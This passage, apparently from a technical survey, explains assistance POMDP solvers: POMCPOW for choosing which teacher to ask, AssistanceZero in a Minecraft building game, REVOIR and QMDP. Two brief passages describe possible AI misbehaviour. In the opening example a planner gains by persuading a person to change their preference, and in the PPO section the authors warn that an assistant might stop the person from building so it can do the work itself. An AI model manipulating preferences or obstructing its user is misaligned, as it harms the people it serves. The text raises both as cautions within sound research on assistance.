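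Trust affects the reward in these models only through what people do. If the hidden variable were the person's preference, changing it could raise the reward directly. Suppose an assistant makes good tea, worth 10 to a tea drinker, but poor coffee, worth 6 to a coffee drinker. If the assistant could persuade a coffee drinker to prefer tea, a planner that scores each drink by the person's current preference would count the change as a gain of 4. A planner with a fixed θ has no such incentive, because no action in its model can change what the person wants.

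## Choosing which teacher to ask: POMCPOW with unknown utilities

The robots and assistants described so far learn from one person at a time. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings rely on many people, whose care and knowledge vary, but usually treat them all as a single teacher. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) cite three well-known projects that did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They study an agent that knows how reliable each teacher is and plans whom to ask and when. Their solver is POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening), a version of POMCP designed for observations that vary continuously.

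### A bandit with hidden rewards

The slot-machine problem behind UCB1 is a multi-armed bandit, where each machine is an arm and the agent sees the reward from every pull. In a hidden utility bandit, the agent sees which item it gets from a pull but not how much the item is worth. To learn about the items' worth, it must use a turn to ask a teacher to compare two of them.

The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. Application papers are worth 8 to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, and each of three conferences publishes a different mix. Each day, the system either recommends a conference, from which the student reads a random paper, or asks one of three professors which of two types is more relevant. The professors all judge by the same scores but are not equally reliable. A professor with reliability β prefers type i to type j with probability

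1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(i) − U(j))))

where U is the utility. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again. The three professors have β = 0, 0.01 and 50.

As a POMDP, the problem has these parts:

- The state consists of every item's utility and every arm's mix of items. It never changes.
- The actions are to pull an arm or ask a teacher, which makes six in the example.
- After a pull, the agent observes an item. After a question, it observes which two items the teacher compared and which one the teacher preferred.
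- The reward is the arm's expected utility, or minus the teacher's fee. The professors charge nothing, but a question uses up a day.

The problem is an assistance POMDP with several human teachers, who act only when the agent asks them to. The agent chooses which teacher to ask, but a fixed rule picks the two items in the question. In the experiments, this rule picks them at random.

### Why plain POMCP fails with continuous observations

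POMCP's search tree has a separate branch for each observation. Suppose the tea-or-coffee assistant hears the person's answer through a poor microphone, and a program turns the sound into a number. The number averages 1 if the person wants tea and −1 if they want coffee, with a standard deviation of 1. No two simulated answers give exactly the same number, so every simulation starts a new branch and the tree never grows past the first answer.

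*Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) first considers progressive widening, a partial remedy that caps the number of branches. Once a node reaches its cap, each new simulation follows an existing branch and continues from a state stored there. This lets the tree grow deeper, but each branch still holds only one particle, because only one simulation produced that exact observation. Below that point, the search plans as if it already knew the person's preference.

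The search therefore makes the same assumption as QMDP. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a slightly modified version of this algorithm converges to the QMDP values, so extra computing time doesn't help.

The problem shows up when the assistant can also wait, which earns nothing and lets it hear only background noise. Asking appears to be worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, and waiting appears to be worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The assistant waits forever, because at every step it expects to know the person's preference at the next one.

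### Capped branches and weighted particles

POMCPOW keeps the cap but changes how particles reach a branch. One step of a simulation works as follows:

1. Choose an action by the UCB1 rule and simulate it, which gives a next state s′ and an observation o.
2. If the action has at most k × N^α branches after N visits, add a branch for o. Otherwise pick an existing branch at random. (The constant α has nothing to do with α-vectors.)
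3. Add s′ to the particles in that branch, with a weight equal to the probability density of the branch's observation given s′.
4. If the branch is new, finish with a rollout. If not, draw a particle from the branch according to the weights and continue from there.

Suppose one branch stands for a sound of 0.4. The density of that sound is 0.333 for a person who wants tea and 0.150 for one who wants coffee. If 50 simulated people of each kind arrive in the branch, the weights give a belief of 0.69 in tea, as Bayes' rule does. The search now accounts for the doubt that remains after one answer, and for the fact that waiting is useless because background noise is equally likely whatever the person wants.

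For one test problem, Sunberg and Kochenderfer set k to 5 and α to 1/15, which allows 8 branches after 1,000 visits and 13 after a million. They suggest that a fixed number of branches might work as well. Computing the weights requires observation probabilities as well as a simulator, but an assistant that models the person with πᴴ already has those probabilities.

Each solver in the comparison had one second of computing time per action. In Light Dark, an agent must stop at an exact spot but has to detour to a lit area to locate itself accurately. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its enemy with active sonar, but the sonar alerts the enemy. In the third task, a car changes lanes among drivers whose driving styles are hidden.

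| Task | POMCPOW | POMCP with widening only | DESPOT | POMCP with rounded observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 56.1 | −7.3 | −6.8 | 61.1 |
| Sub Hunt | 69.2 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Lane changes | 30.9 | 29.6 | 36.0 | – |

QMDP scored −6.4 on Light Dark and 28.0 on Sub Hunt, almost the same as POMCP with widening only, as the theorem suggests. Rounding the observations worked very well in Light Dark, where each observation is a single number, but not in Sub Hunt, where each is eight sonar readings. In the driving task, the car learns about the other drivers just by watching them, so it has no reason to give up reward for information. DESPOT did best on that task.

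### What is continuous in the teacher problem

Only the hidden state of the teacher problem is continuous. With three types of paper, there are nine possible observations: three types the student might read, and two possible answers for each of three pairs. Simulated observations often match, so the failure that POMCPOW was built to fix wouldn't occur. Freedman and colleagues chose POMCPOW because its weighted particles cope with large state spaces, and they also discretized the utilities and the mixes. In the published version, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2026), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues say they deliberately kept the set of utility functions small enough for exact Bayesian updates.

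Exact updates are easier here than the number of states suggests. If each utility has 11 possible values and the shares in each conference's mix are multiples of 0.1, there are about 383 million states. But the agent learns nothing about utilities from reading a paper, since it never sees its reward, and nothing about the mixes from a professor's answer. If its beliefs about the utilities and the mixes start out independent, they stay independent, and it needs only 1,331 numbers for the utilities and 66 for each conference.

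The theory behind the method is weaker. Freedman and colleagues say that it inherits a guarantee from POMCPOW that its choices become optimal with enough simulations, but Sunberg and Kochenderfer wrote that the theoretical properties of their algorithms remained to be proven. Three years later, *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) claimed the first global convergence guarantee for any solver on fully continuous POMDPs. POMCP's convergence proof covers finite observations but not the redrawing of particles in step 4. Freedman and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on the number of questions needed to learn the utilities. Both bounds fall as the required confidence rises, which is backwards, so neither is usable as it stands.

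### Three professors

Freedman and colleagues tested their method, active teacher selection, on 20 versions of the recommendation problem, with 25 runs of each and γ = 0.99. Its rollouts always recommend the conference that looks best under the current belief, which worked better than random rollouts.

They compared it with two kinds of baseline. One chooses at random, either from all six actions or from the conferences only. The other, which they call naive, explores at random for a fixed period, estimates the utilities and then recommends the same conference every day. Active selection earned the most discounted reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately, although the naive baselines also tended to find the best conference.

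The naive baselines had a serious handicap, because they estimated the utilities from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01. She gives the right answer only about 51% of the time. To turn her answers into a difference in utility, they invert the Boltzmann formula:

U(i) − U(j) = −(1/β) × ln(1/P − 1)

where P is the share of answers that favour i. After 100 answers about one pair, P has a standard error of about 0.05. Dividing by a β of 0.01 turns this into an error of about 20 points, while the real differences are between 3 and 7. Active selection could consult a professor who is practically never wrong, so part of its advantage may come from better teachers rather than better planning.

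A comparison without this problem used the same planner but assigned a random professor to each question. This version recommended all the conferences about equally often, so it usually missed the best one. Choosing the teacher matters in this group because two of the three professors answer almost at random. It would presumably matter less if all the annotators were fairly good.

In another test, the professors charged fees in the ratio 1:2:3. As fees rose, the planner asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, but its overall performance fell only slightly.

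### When a less reliable teacher is worth asking

The professor with β = 50 always prefers application papers to benchmark papers, whether they are worth 8 or 6. Her answers show which type she values more but not by how much, and sometimes which conference is better depends on the size of that difference.

Suppose one conference publishes 80% application and 20% theory papers, and another, with a mix chosen only for illustration, publishes 40% application and 60% benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8, the conferences average 6.6 and 6.2, so the first is better. If they are worth 6, the averages are 5.0 and 5.4, so the second is better. A professor who sometimes makes mistakes can help, because she makes more of them when the averages are close.

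The table shows how often each professor would prefer application papers in the two cases, which are equally likely at the start. It also includes a professor with β = 1. The last column gives the total improvement in later recommendations from asking one question about this pair.

| β | If worth 8 | If worth 6 | Gain from one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% | 0.1 |
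| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The professor with β = 1 is by far the most informative. If she answers "benchmark", the probability that application papers are worth only 6 rises from 50% to 85%. Even so, the system should not ask her, because it would give up a day's recommendation worth 5.8, which is more than it would gain from her answer. With γ at 0.999, the gain would be about 44, so asking her would be worthwhile. The professor with β = 0.01 is informative in principle, as Freedman and colleagues point out, but the system would need almost 60,000 of her answers about this pair to become 95% sure.

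In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) had found better evidence for the effect with a more useful range of teachers. They simulated 21 teachers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. For each of 100 questions, the learner chose the teacher whose answer it expected to reduce its error most. This gave more accurate results than always asking the most reliable teacher. The best β started high, while the learner was finding out which restaurants were better, and fell as it began to estimate how much better they were.

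This learner plans only one question ahead, and its problem includes no penalty for asking. Freedman and colleagues' planner considers longer sequences and can choose not to query any teacher if none is worth querying.

### Testing vaccines

The second application is a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines are the arms, and the teachers are replaced by tests for the disease, which differ in price and accuracy. At each step, the agent either vaccinates someone or pays for a test.

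Active selection identified the most effective vaccine with few tests. The naive baselines also identified it but spent too much on testing. A baseline that vaccinated at random and never tested also earned a high reward without learning which vaccine was best, because the POMDP rewards only what happens during the trial. If the purpose of a trial is to guide later vaccinations, the reward should include them.

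The cost of the tests is also uncertain, because Freedman and colleagues say they multiplied the prices by 0.05, but the costs they list match a factor of 0.005.

### If the reliabilities are unknown or wrong

The planner needs a β for every teacher. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from repeated comparisons of the same two items. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, then

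β × Δ = ln(1/P − 1)

where Δ is the difference in utility. A teacher who is wrong 27% of the time has a β × Δ of about 1, and one who is wrong 5% of the time has about 3, so the second is about three times as reliable. The method assumes that a teacher's repeated answers are independent. Someone with a settled but mistaken opinion would give the same wrong answer every time, and someone who made no mistakes in the sample would get an infinite β.

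The planner also cannot separate β from Δ using the answers alone. Doubling every β and halving every utility leaves the predicted answers unchanged, and so does adding 10 to every utility. Neither change affects which conference is best, but both can affect whether a question is worth asking. The planner therefore has to take the scale and level of the utilities from its prior.

Errors in β that differ by topic can also change the recommendation. In the two-conference example, the first conference is better only if application papers are worth more than 7. Suppose the planner assumes a β of 1 for a professor whose β is 0.5 whenever a comparison involves application papers. The planner then infers that application papers are worth 6.5 from her comparisons with benchmark papers, and 4.5 from her comparisons with theory papers. Both estimates are below 7, so the system picks the wrong conference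 and loses 0.4 a day, and further answers only make it more confident. Barnett and colleagues suggest letting β vary to capture this specialization. Adding β to the hidden state is another option, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this makes the planning problem larger and harder to solve.

### Teachers who disagree, and students who change

In this model, all the professors share one utility function. If two professors with β = 50 consistently gave opposite answers, the model could fit those answers only if the two types of paper were almost equally valuable, which neither professor thinks. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of different Boltzmann-rational teachers. They leave the question of whose values should count to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into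 a group decision.

According to their 2026 review of related work, most methods that model differences between teachers take the teachers as given. Some learn a separate hidden variable for each user, and others represent the whole population as a distribution. The closest earlier methods for choosing a teacher either pick the most reliable one or, like the method of Barnett and colleagues, look one question ahead.

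The model also assumes that the utilities stay fixed. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) identifies this as a fundamental assumption of preference learning, which treats people as approximately optimal for a stationary set of preferences. But a PhD student's interests are likely to shift as she reads. Once the system is confident about her interests, it stops asking the professors, and it can't detect the change from the papers she reads because their utility is hidden. It would keep recommending the same conference indefinitely. If the model gave each utility a small chance of changing every day, its uncertainty would slowly grow again, and eventually it would be worth taking a day to ask another question.

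## Building a house in Minecraft: AssistanceZero

The methods above all start from a list of things the person might want, such as two drinks, ten recipes or four types of coworker. There are too many possible Minecraft houses to list this way. Laidlaw and colleagues used house-building to test AssistanceZero, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict what the person will do next and what the finished house will look like. It plans with these predictions instead of an explicit belief.

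### The building game

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build by placing and breaking cubes. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each of its 1,100 locations holds one of ten block types, one of which is air. At each step, the person and the assistant can each wait, move, break a block or place one. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment, for example because the location is out of reach. (Placing, breaking and moving come to only about 12,100. The larger number seems to include handing blocks to the other player, which the tested version of the game doesn't use.)

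Each episode has a goal house, taken from a collection that people built for an earlier research project. The person sees the house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant doesn't see the blueprint, so it has to work out what to build by watching the person.

Let d be the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to turn the current grid into the goal house. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces d, so a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one −1. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, evidently by mistake.) If a location should contain wood with probability p, placing wood there has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, ignoring later effects. The assistant should therefore place the block only if it is more than 50% sure that wood belongs there. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge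 of the house, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

### Too many houses to list

The goal house must leave a one-block gap on every side, so it fits within 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations. Ten block types at each location would allow 10⁵⁷⁶ combinations, but Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An α-vector needs an entry for each goal, even in the mixed-observability form that SARSOP uses, so no computer could store even one α-vector.

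POMCP avoids such tables by sampling, and it handled about 10⁵⁶ states in PacMan. But a goal house never changes, so particles run out as they did in Battleship. If each block the person places is consistent with half of the remaining houses, only about one of a million sampled houses would be left after 20 blocks. The simulated person in the first experiments places or breaks about 200. Replacing the lost particles would require a program that generates plausible houses consistent with everything the person has built so far, which is most of the original problem.

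The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ overstates the task's difficulty, because real houses have walls, floors and roofs that follow regular patterns. Still, a program could not just list the houses in the training set, because Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on different houses, and a belief restricted to the training houses would give each of these a probability of zero.

### Why PPO built almost nothing

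Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that doesn't plan ahead. PPO lets a network act, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house that it could see, but when the goal was hidden, a PPO assistant with a memory of past steps contributed 0.0% of the house.

They attribute this failure to noisy rewards. Suppose a block has a 60% chance of being right. Placing it earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages 0.2, and it would take about 100 similar attempts to distinguish that average from zero. The reward also includes whatever the person gained or lost at the same time. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so it most easily learns to stop building.

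Changes to the method helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 versions, and the best built 7.2% of the house. It had no memory, received reward only for its own actions and got an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. The worst version did so much damage that its net contribution was −14.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might then benefit from stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

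One of the changes was to train the PPO network to predict the goal house as well. This reduced the best version's contribution from 7.2% to 2.8%. Learning to predict the goal is therefore not enough if the assistant still has to learn from noisy rewards how to act on its predictions.

### Planning with predictions

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's search needs to know what position each move leads to and how good the result is. In the building game, the next position also depends on the person's action, and the reward depends on the hidden house. AssistanceZero predicts both. Its network takes the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

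- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The reward-parameter head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the goal house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the person could take next.

AlphaZero has the first two heads, and AssistanceZero adds the others. A simulation in the search works as follows:

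1. At history h, choose the assistant's action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average return of earlier simulations, N counts them, and π is the policy head's probability.
2. Draw the person's action from the human-action head.
3. Apply both actions to the grid and estimate the reward from the block probabilities.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a new history. Run the network on that history, and use the value head's estimate where POMCP would use a rollout.
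5. Update the averages along the path.

Unlike UCB1, the formula in step 1 lets the search skip actions that the policy head gives little probability. This helps because AssistanceZero runs only 100 simulations per decision during training.

Step 3 would normally require a sum over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. But d is a sum over locations, so the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs at that location. The search can therefore calculate the expected reward, 2p − 1, by looking up p among the 11,000 probabilities from the reward-parameter head.

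The person's action carries information about the house, so the search evaluates it using the predictions the network makes afterward. Suppose the network gives a location a 30% chance of being wood, and the simulated person then places wood there. If the network raises that to 95%, the person's action is worth 0.9, whereas the old prediction would have made it worth −0.4. The assistant's own action reveals nothing about the goal, so the search evaluates it using the earlier predictions, which give the same value on average as the later ones but with less noise.

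Unlike POMCP, AssistanceZero doesn't sample a goal for each simulation. The human-action head approximates the average over all goals,

P(aᴴ | h) = Σ_θ b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | x, θ)

and the network revises its block predictions after each simulated action. With perfect predictions, both methods would produce the same histories with the same probabilities. In the tea-or-coffee problem, for example, a perfect human-action head would give "tea" a probability of 0.5 as the first answer, and the reward-parameter head would then give the person an 85% chance of wanting tea. But AssistanceZero learns this update from examples instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule, so nothing guarantees that it is right.

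### How the search trains the network

AssistanceZero alternates between playing 256 games in parallel, using the search to choose the assistant's actions, and training each head on the results. The policy head learns to match the share of simulations that the search gave each action. The value head learns to predict the rewards that followed, and the human-action head learns to predict what the simulated person did. The reward-parameter head learns from the true goal house, which is available during training but hidden from the assistant. A better network makes the next round of searches more accurate, which gives the policy head better examples.

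The reward-parameter head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the predictions the network had made when it collected the data. Without this penalty, the assistant's contribution fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, although the error ranges overlap. Without memory, it fell to −0.6%, which is unsurprising when the evidence is spread over hundreds of steps.

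### What the block probabilities leave out

A developer can inspect the block probabilities at each location, but these don't specify a belief over whole houses. Suppose a wall has 100 blocks and is equally likely to be all wood or all stone. The reward-parameter head should give every location a 50% chance of wood. It should give the same output if the person chose wood or stone separately for each block, with equal odds, which would allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible walls. The network's memory may distinguish the two cases, but to check, a developer would have to show the network one wooden block and see whether its predictions for the other 99 change.

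This doesn't matter in this game because the reward is counted one block at a time. It would matter if the person valued the wall only when it was finished in the right material. An all-wood wall would then have a 50% chance of being right, but multiplying the separate probabilities would give 0.5¹⁰⁰. The planner would need a belief over whole walls to calculate the expected reward.

An explicit belief also keeps the prior over goals separate from the model of the person. If people build in a different order than expected, a developer can change πᴴ and apply Bayes' rule again. AssistanceZero's network combines both in its weights, so the developer has to retrain it. But the network never gives any type of block a probability of exactly zero, so it doesn't permanently rule out the right house, whereas a set of particles can.

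### Results with a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person who had learned to build by imitating real players. The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes with houses from the test set. "Human actions" is the number of blocks the simulated person placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
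| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair finished more of the house and the simulated person did about a fifth less work.

Removing the search during the test made almost no difference, so the search must have helped mainly during training, when it supplied examples for the policy head to copy. The trained policy head could choose equally well without looking ahead, so the finished assistant doesn't need to plan online as POMCP does. A longer search might still improve the results, because the tests used only 20 simulations per decision, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time.

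The comparison also shows that AssistanceZero didn't beat PPO just by using more computation at test time, but it doesn't show which part of the training made the difference. AssistanceZero learned from the search, used predicted rewards that were less noisy, and trained for about 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report a baseline that would be useful here, an assistant with the same reward-parameter head that places any block with a predicted probability above 50%.

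### Simulating the person

Millions of training steps require a simulated person, and an assistant trained with an unrealistic one may be no help to real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant. They then compared eight human models of three kinds:

- Two models learned to build as efficiently as possible by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational person.
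- Three learned to imitate the recorded players, a method called behaviour cloning. One used the episodes without an assistant, one used those with an assistant, and one used both.
- Three used piKL, a method that runs a tree search for good actions but favours those that a behaviour-cloning model considers likely.

When a model had several versions, the table shows the one trained on all the recordings. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

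| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, the behaviour-cloning model typically gave the person's real action a probability of about 15%, while the AlphaZero model gave it about 0.1%. The behaviour-cloning model builds too slowly because its small errors accumulate and lead it into situations that the recorded players never got into, where it has no good example to follow. The search in piKL corrects this but slightly reduces accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted how strongly piKL favours the imitated actions to make it build at about the speed of real people.

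They also trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. This is a reason for caution about the many methods that assume a Boltzmann-rational person. The poor results may also reflect how fast the PPO and AlphaZero models build. They finish about 80% of the house in three minutes, which leaves little for an assistant to learn to do.

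In their remaining experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model trained on all the recordings as the simulated person. Working alone, it completed 90.0% of the house with 245 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the pair completed 92.6%, and the simulated person needed 179 actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the AssistanceZero assistant with two that resemble common language-model products. The first learned to predict a simulated builder's next action without seeing the goal, much as an autocomplete program predicts a programmer's next line. The second started from that network and learned to imitate the experienced player who had acted as the assistant in the recordings, which resembles supervised fine-tuning, a stage in the training of most chatbots. These two assistants built only 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, respectively. The result doesn't show that AssistanceZero would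 beat the usual methods for training chatbots, because the second assistant had only nine episodes of expert assistance to learn from and the researchers did not test an assistant trained on human ratings.

### Sixteen people building real houses

The human study had 16 participants. Each was assigned a different house from the test set and built it five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. The order varied so that improvement with practice would not favour any one condition. The experimenters told participants nothing about the assistants.

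Participants rated the helpfulness of each assistant from 1 to 5. The averages, with 90% confidence intervals, were:

- 1.7 ± 0.3 for the fine-tuned assistant
- 3.1 ± 0.4 for AssistanceZero
- 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (one-sided p < 0.05). They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

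This is encouraging evidence that training with a simulated person can carry over to real people, since the simulation was based on only five people. But the study was small, and its count of the blocks participants placed and broke leaves out the effort of monitoring the assistant. According to a caption in the paper, participants rated AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert, but the results section describes a "sizeable gap", which fits the ratings better.

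### A best response to one model of the person

AssistanceZero solves an assistance POMDP, although the paper's title describes it as solving assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues fix the human model before they train the assistant, so the assistant learns an approximate best response to that model. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) define solving the game as finding the pair of human and robot policies that together earn the most reward.

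The difference matters because the person might do better by teaching. When the piKL model searches for its next action, it assumes the other player will do nothing, so it never plans to place a block to inform the assistant. In the cooking games, the person's teaching made a bigger difference than the robot's training. Laidlaw and colleagues do say that their assistant seems to understand some pragmatic communication. It could have learned this from the part of the piKL model trained by imitation, since half of the recordings included an assistant.

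Solving the full game with a guarantee is much harder. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe AssistanceZero as working well in practice but say that provably optimal play remains an open problem. With their own algorithms, both players learn over many rounds, and the average reward eventually approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would achieve. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

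These guarantees don't extend to the building game. The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, which would be 10⁴⁰⁰ in this game. The guarantees also assume that the assistant sees its reward after every round, which here would tell it whether each block was correct.

### Reusing the method

Laidlaw and colleagues released their code, and the company Gensyn has built a public demonstration on it. Gensyn's product announcement, *Introducing BlockAssist*, says the demonstration follows the AssistanceZero setup and that the company plans to apply it beyond Minecraft. The announcement is not an independent replication, and no replication with measured results appears to have been published.

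Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how the method could train a language model, though they report no experiments with this idea. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

The reward-parameter head would be hard to transfer to requests in ordinary language, because it relies on dividing a house into 1,100 locations with ten options each, and a request has no such grid. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) say in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that AssistanceZero and earlier solvers cannot be applied to goals and conversations in natural language. Their alternative, REVOIR, returns to an explicit belief. A language model proposes several readings of the user's request and weights each by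 how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the penalty for asking.

On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. A language model simulated the users, with a different user model from the one REVOIR used for planning. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit.

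REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so in the tea-or-coffee problem it would serve a drink after a single answer, which is too early.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a method that also keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language and updates it during the conversation. With this method, developers can read the goals and their probabilities, which they can't do for whole houses in AssistanceZero. The goals can also change as the conversation continues, whereas θ in the building game is fixed.

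A language-model assistant trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' recipe would still depend on the simulated person it trained with. Recent studies of other training methods suggest that this is a serious weakness. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues found that assistants trained with a single language model as the user learned narrow strategies that exploited that model's most typical behaviour and worked poorly with other simulated users and with real people. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), two assistants trained with ideal simulated users each lost about 11 percentage points when the user left out information. Training with less forthcoming users recovered about eight points for the smaller assistant but almost nothing for the larger one, though the larger one's results come from single runs.

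A more realistic simulated user can help, as it did in Minecraft. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a user simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Assistants trained with it did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine user models that neither group had seen in training.

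## Building with blocks: games settled in one step

AssistanceZero needed about eight million training steps to learn one building game. Planning as if the person's goal will become known right after the next action takes much less computation. That assumption is usually false, but it does little harm on some tasks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games in which it is exactly right.

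### Planning as if the goal were about to be revealed

This is the QMDP approximation, which later papers credit to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The solver first treats each goal θ as known and computes Q_θ(x, a), the value of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for that goal. It then picks the action with the highest average

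Q(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(x, a)

In the tea-or-coffee problem, as in the version with the poor microphone, QMDP assigns a value of 9.5 minus the action's penalty to any action that postpones serving. Asking is worth 8.5, and serving tea is worth 30p − 20, so the assistant asks until p passes 0.95. That happens at a lead of two, so QMDP chooses the optimal policy here, although it estimates the policy's value at 8.5 and the actual value is 5.41.

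QMDP reaches this policy for the wrong reason, since it would still value asking at 8.5 if the person's answers were pure noise. If the assistant could ask about the person's favourite colour for a penalty of 0.5, QMDP would value that question at 9.0 and ask it forever, because it ignores how informative a question is and prefers to put off the decision with the smaller penalty. QMDP can also ask when it should guess. With a penalty of 12 per question, the best policy is to guess, which earns −5, but QMDP values asking at −2.5, so it asks once and earns about −6.8.

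QMDP is also known as hindsight optimization, because it lets the assistant choose the best plan for each goal separately, as if it already knew the goal. This can only raise the estimated value, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that a QMDP backup never gives a lower value than an exact one. The paper places a third method, the fast informed bound, between the two. That method assumes that the agent will learn which state it has just left. If the world is visible and the goal never changes, learning that state means learning the goal, so for an assistant the fast informed bound is no tighter than QMDP.

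### Help that suits several goals

QMDP works well when the machine gets information without having to seek it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used it for a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. The person wants to grasp one of several objects, and every movement of the joysticks is evidence about which one. The arm adds its own movement to the person's. It doesn't need to ask questions, and Javdani and colleagues argue that people would be frustrated if the arm worked against them to learn more.

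The usual approach was to predict a single goal and help only once it could be predicted with high confidence. QMDP can help earlier. If two objects lie ahead of the hand, moving forward brings it closer to both, so the arm moves forward even when the objects are equally likely to be the goal. If the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, so the arm waits for the person to indicate a direction.

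Ten people used both methods to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with QMDP (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). They rated the older method higher, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 4.1, but the difference was not significant. One participant disliked feeling that the QMDP arm had "a mind of its own".

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) added a harder task, in which 23 people used a robot arm to spear a bite of food. The older method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level at which it starts helping, and it helped only 31% of the time. People preferred QMDP on this task, so early help seems worth some loss of control when steering by hand is difficult.

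*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines QMDP with spoken instructions. In one of its two test environments, a person and a robot collect keys and open doors to reach one of four gems. The person might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys. For each gem, the robot works out a joint plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that plan in mind. It uses these estimates and the person's movements to update its belief about which gem the person wants, then chooses its actions with QMDP.

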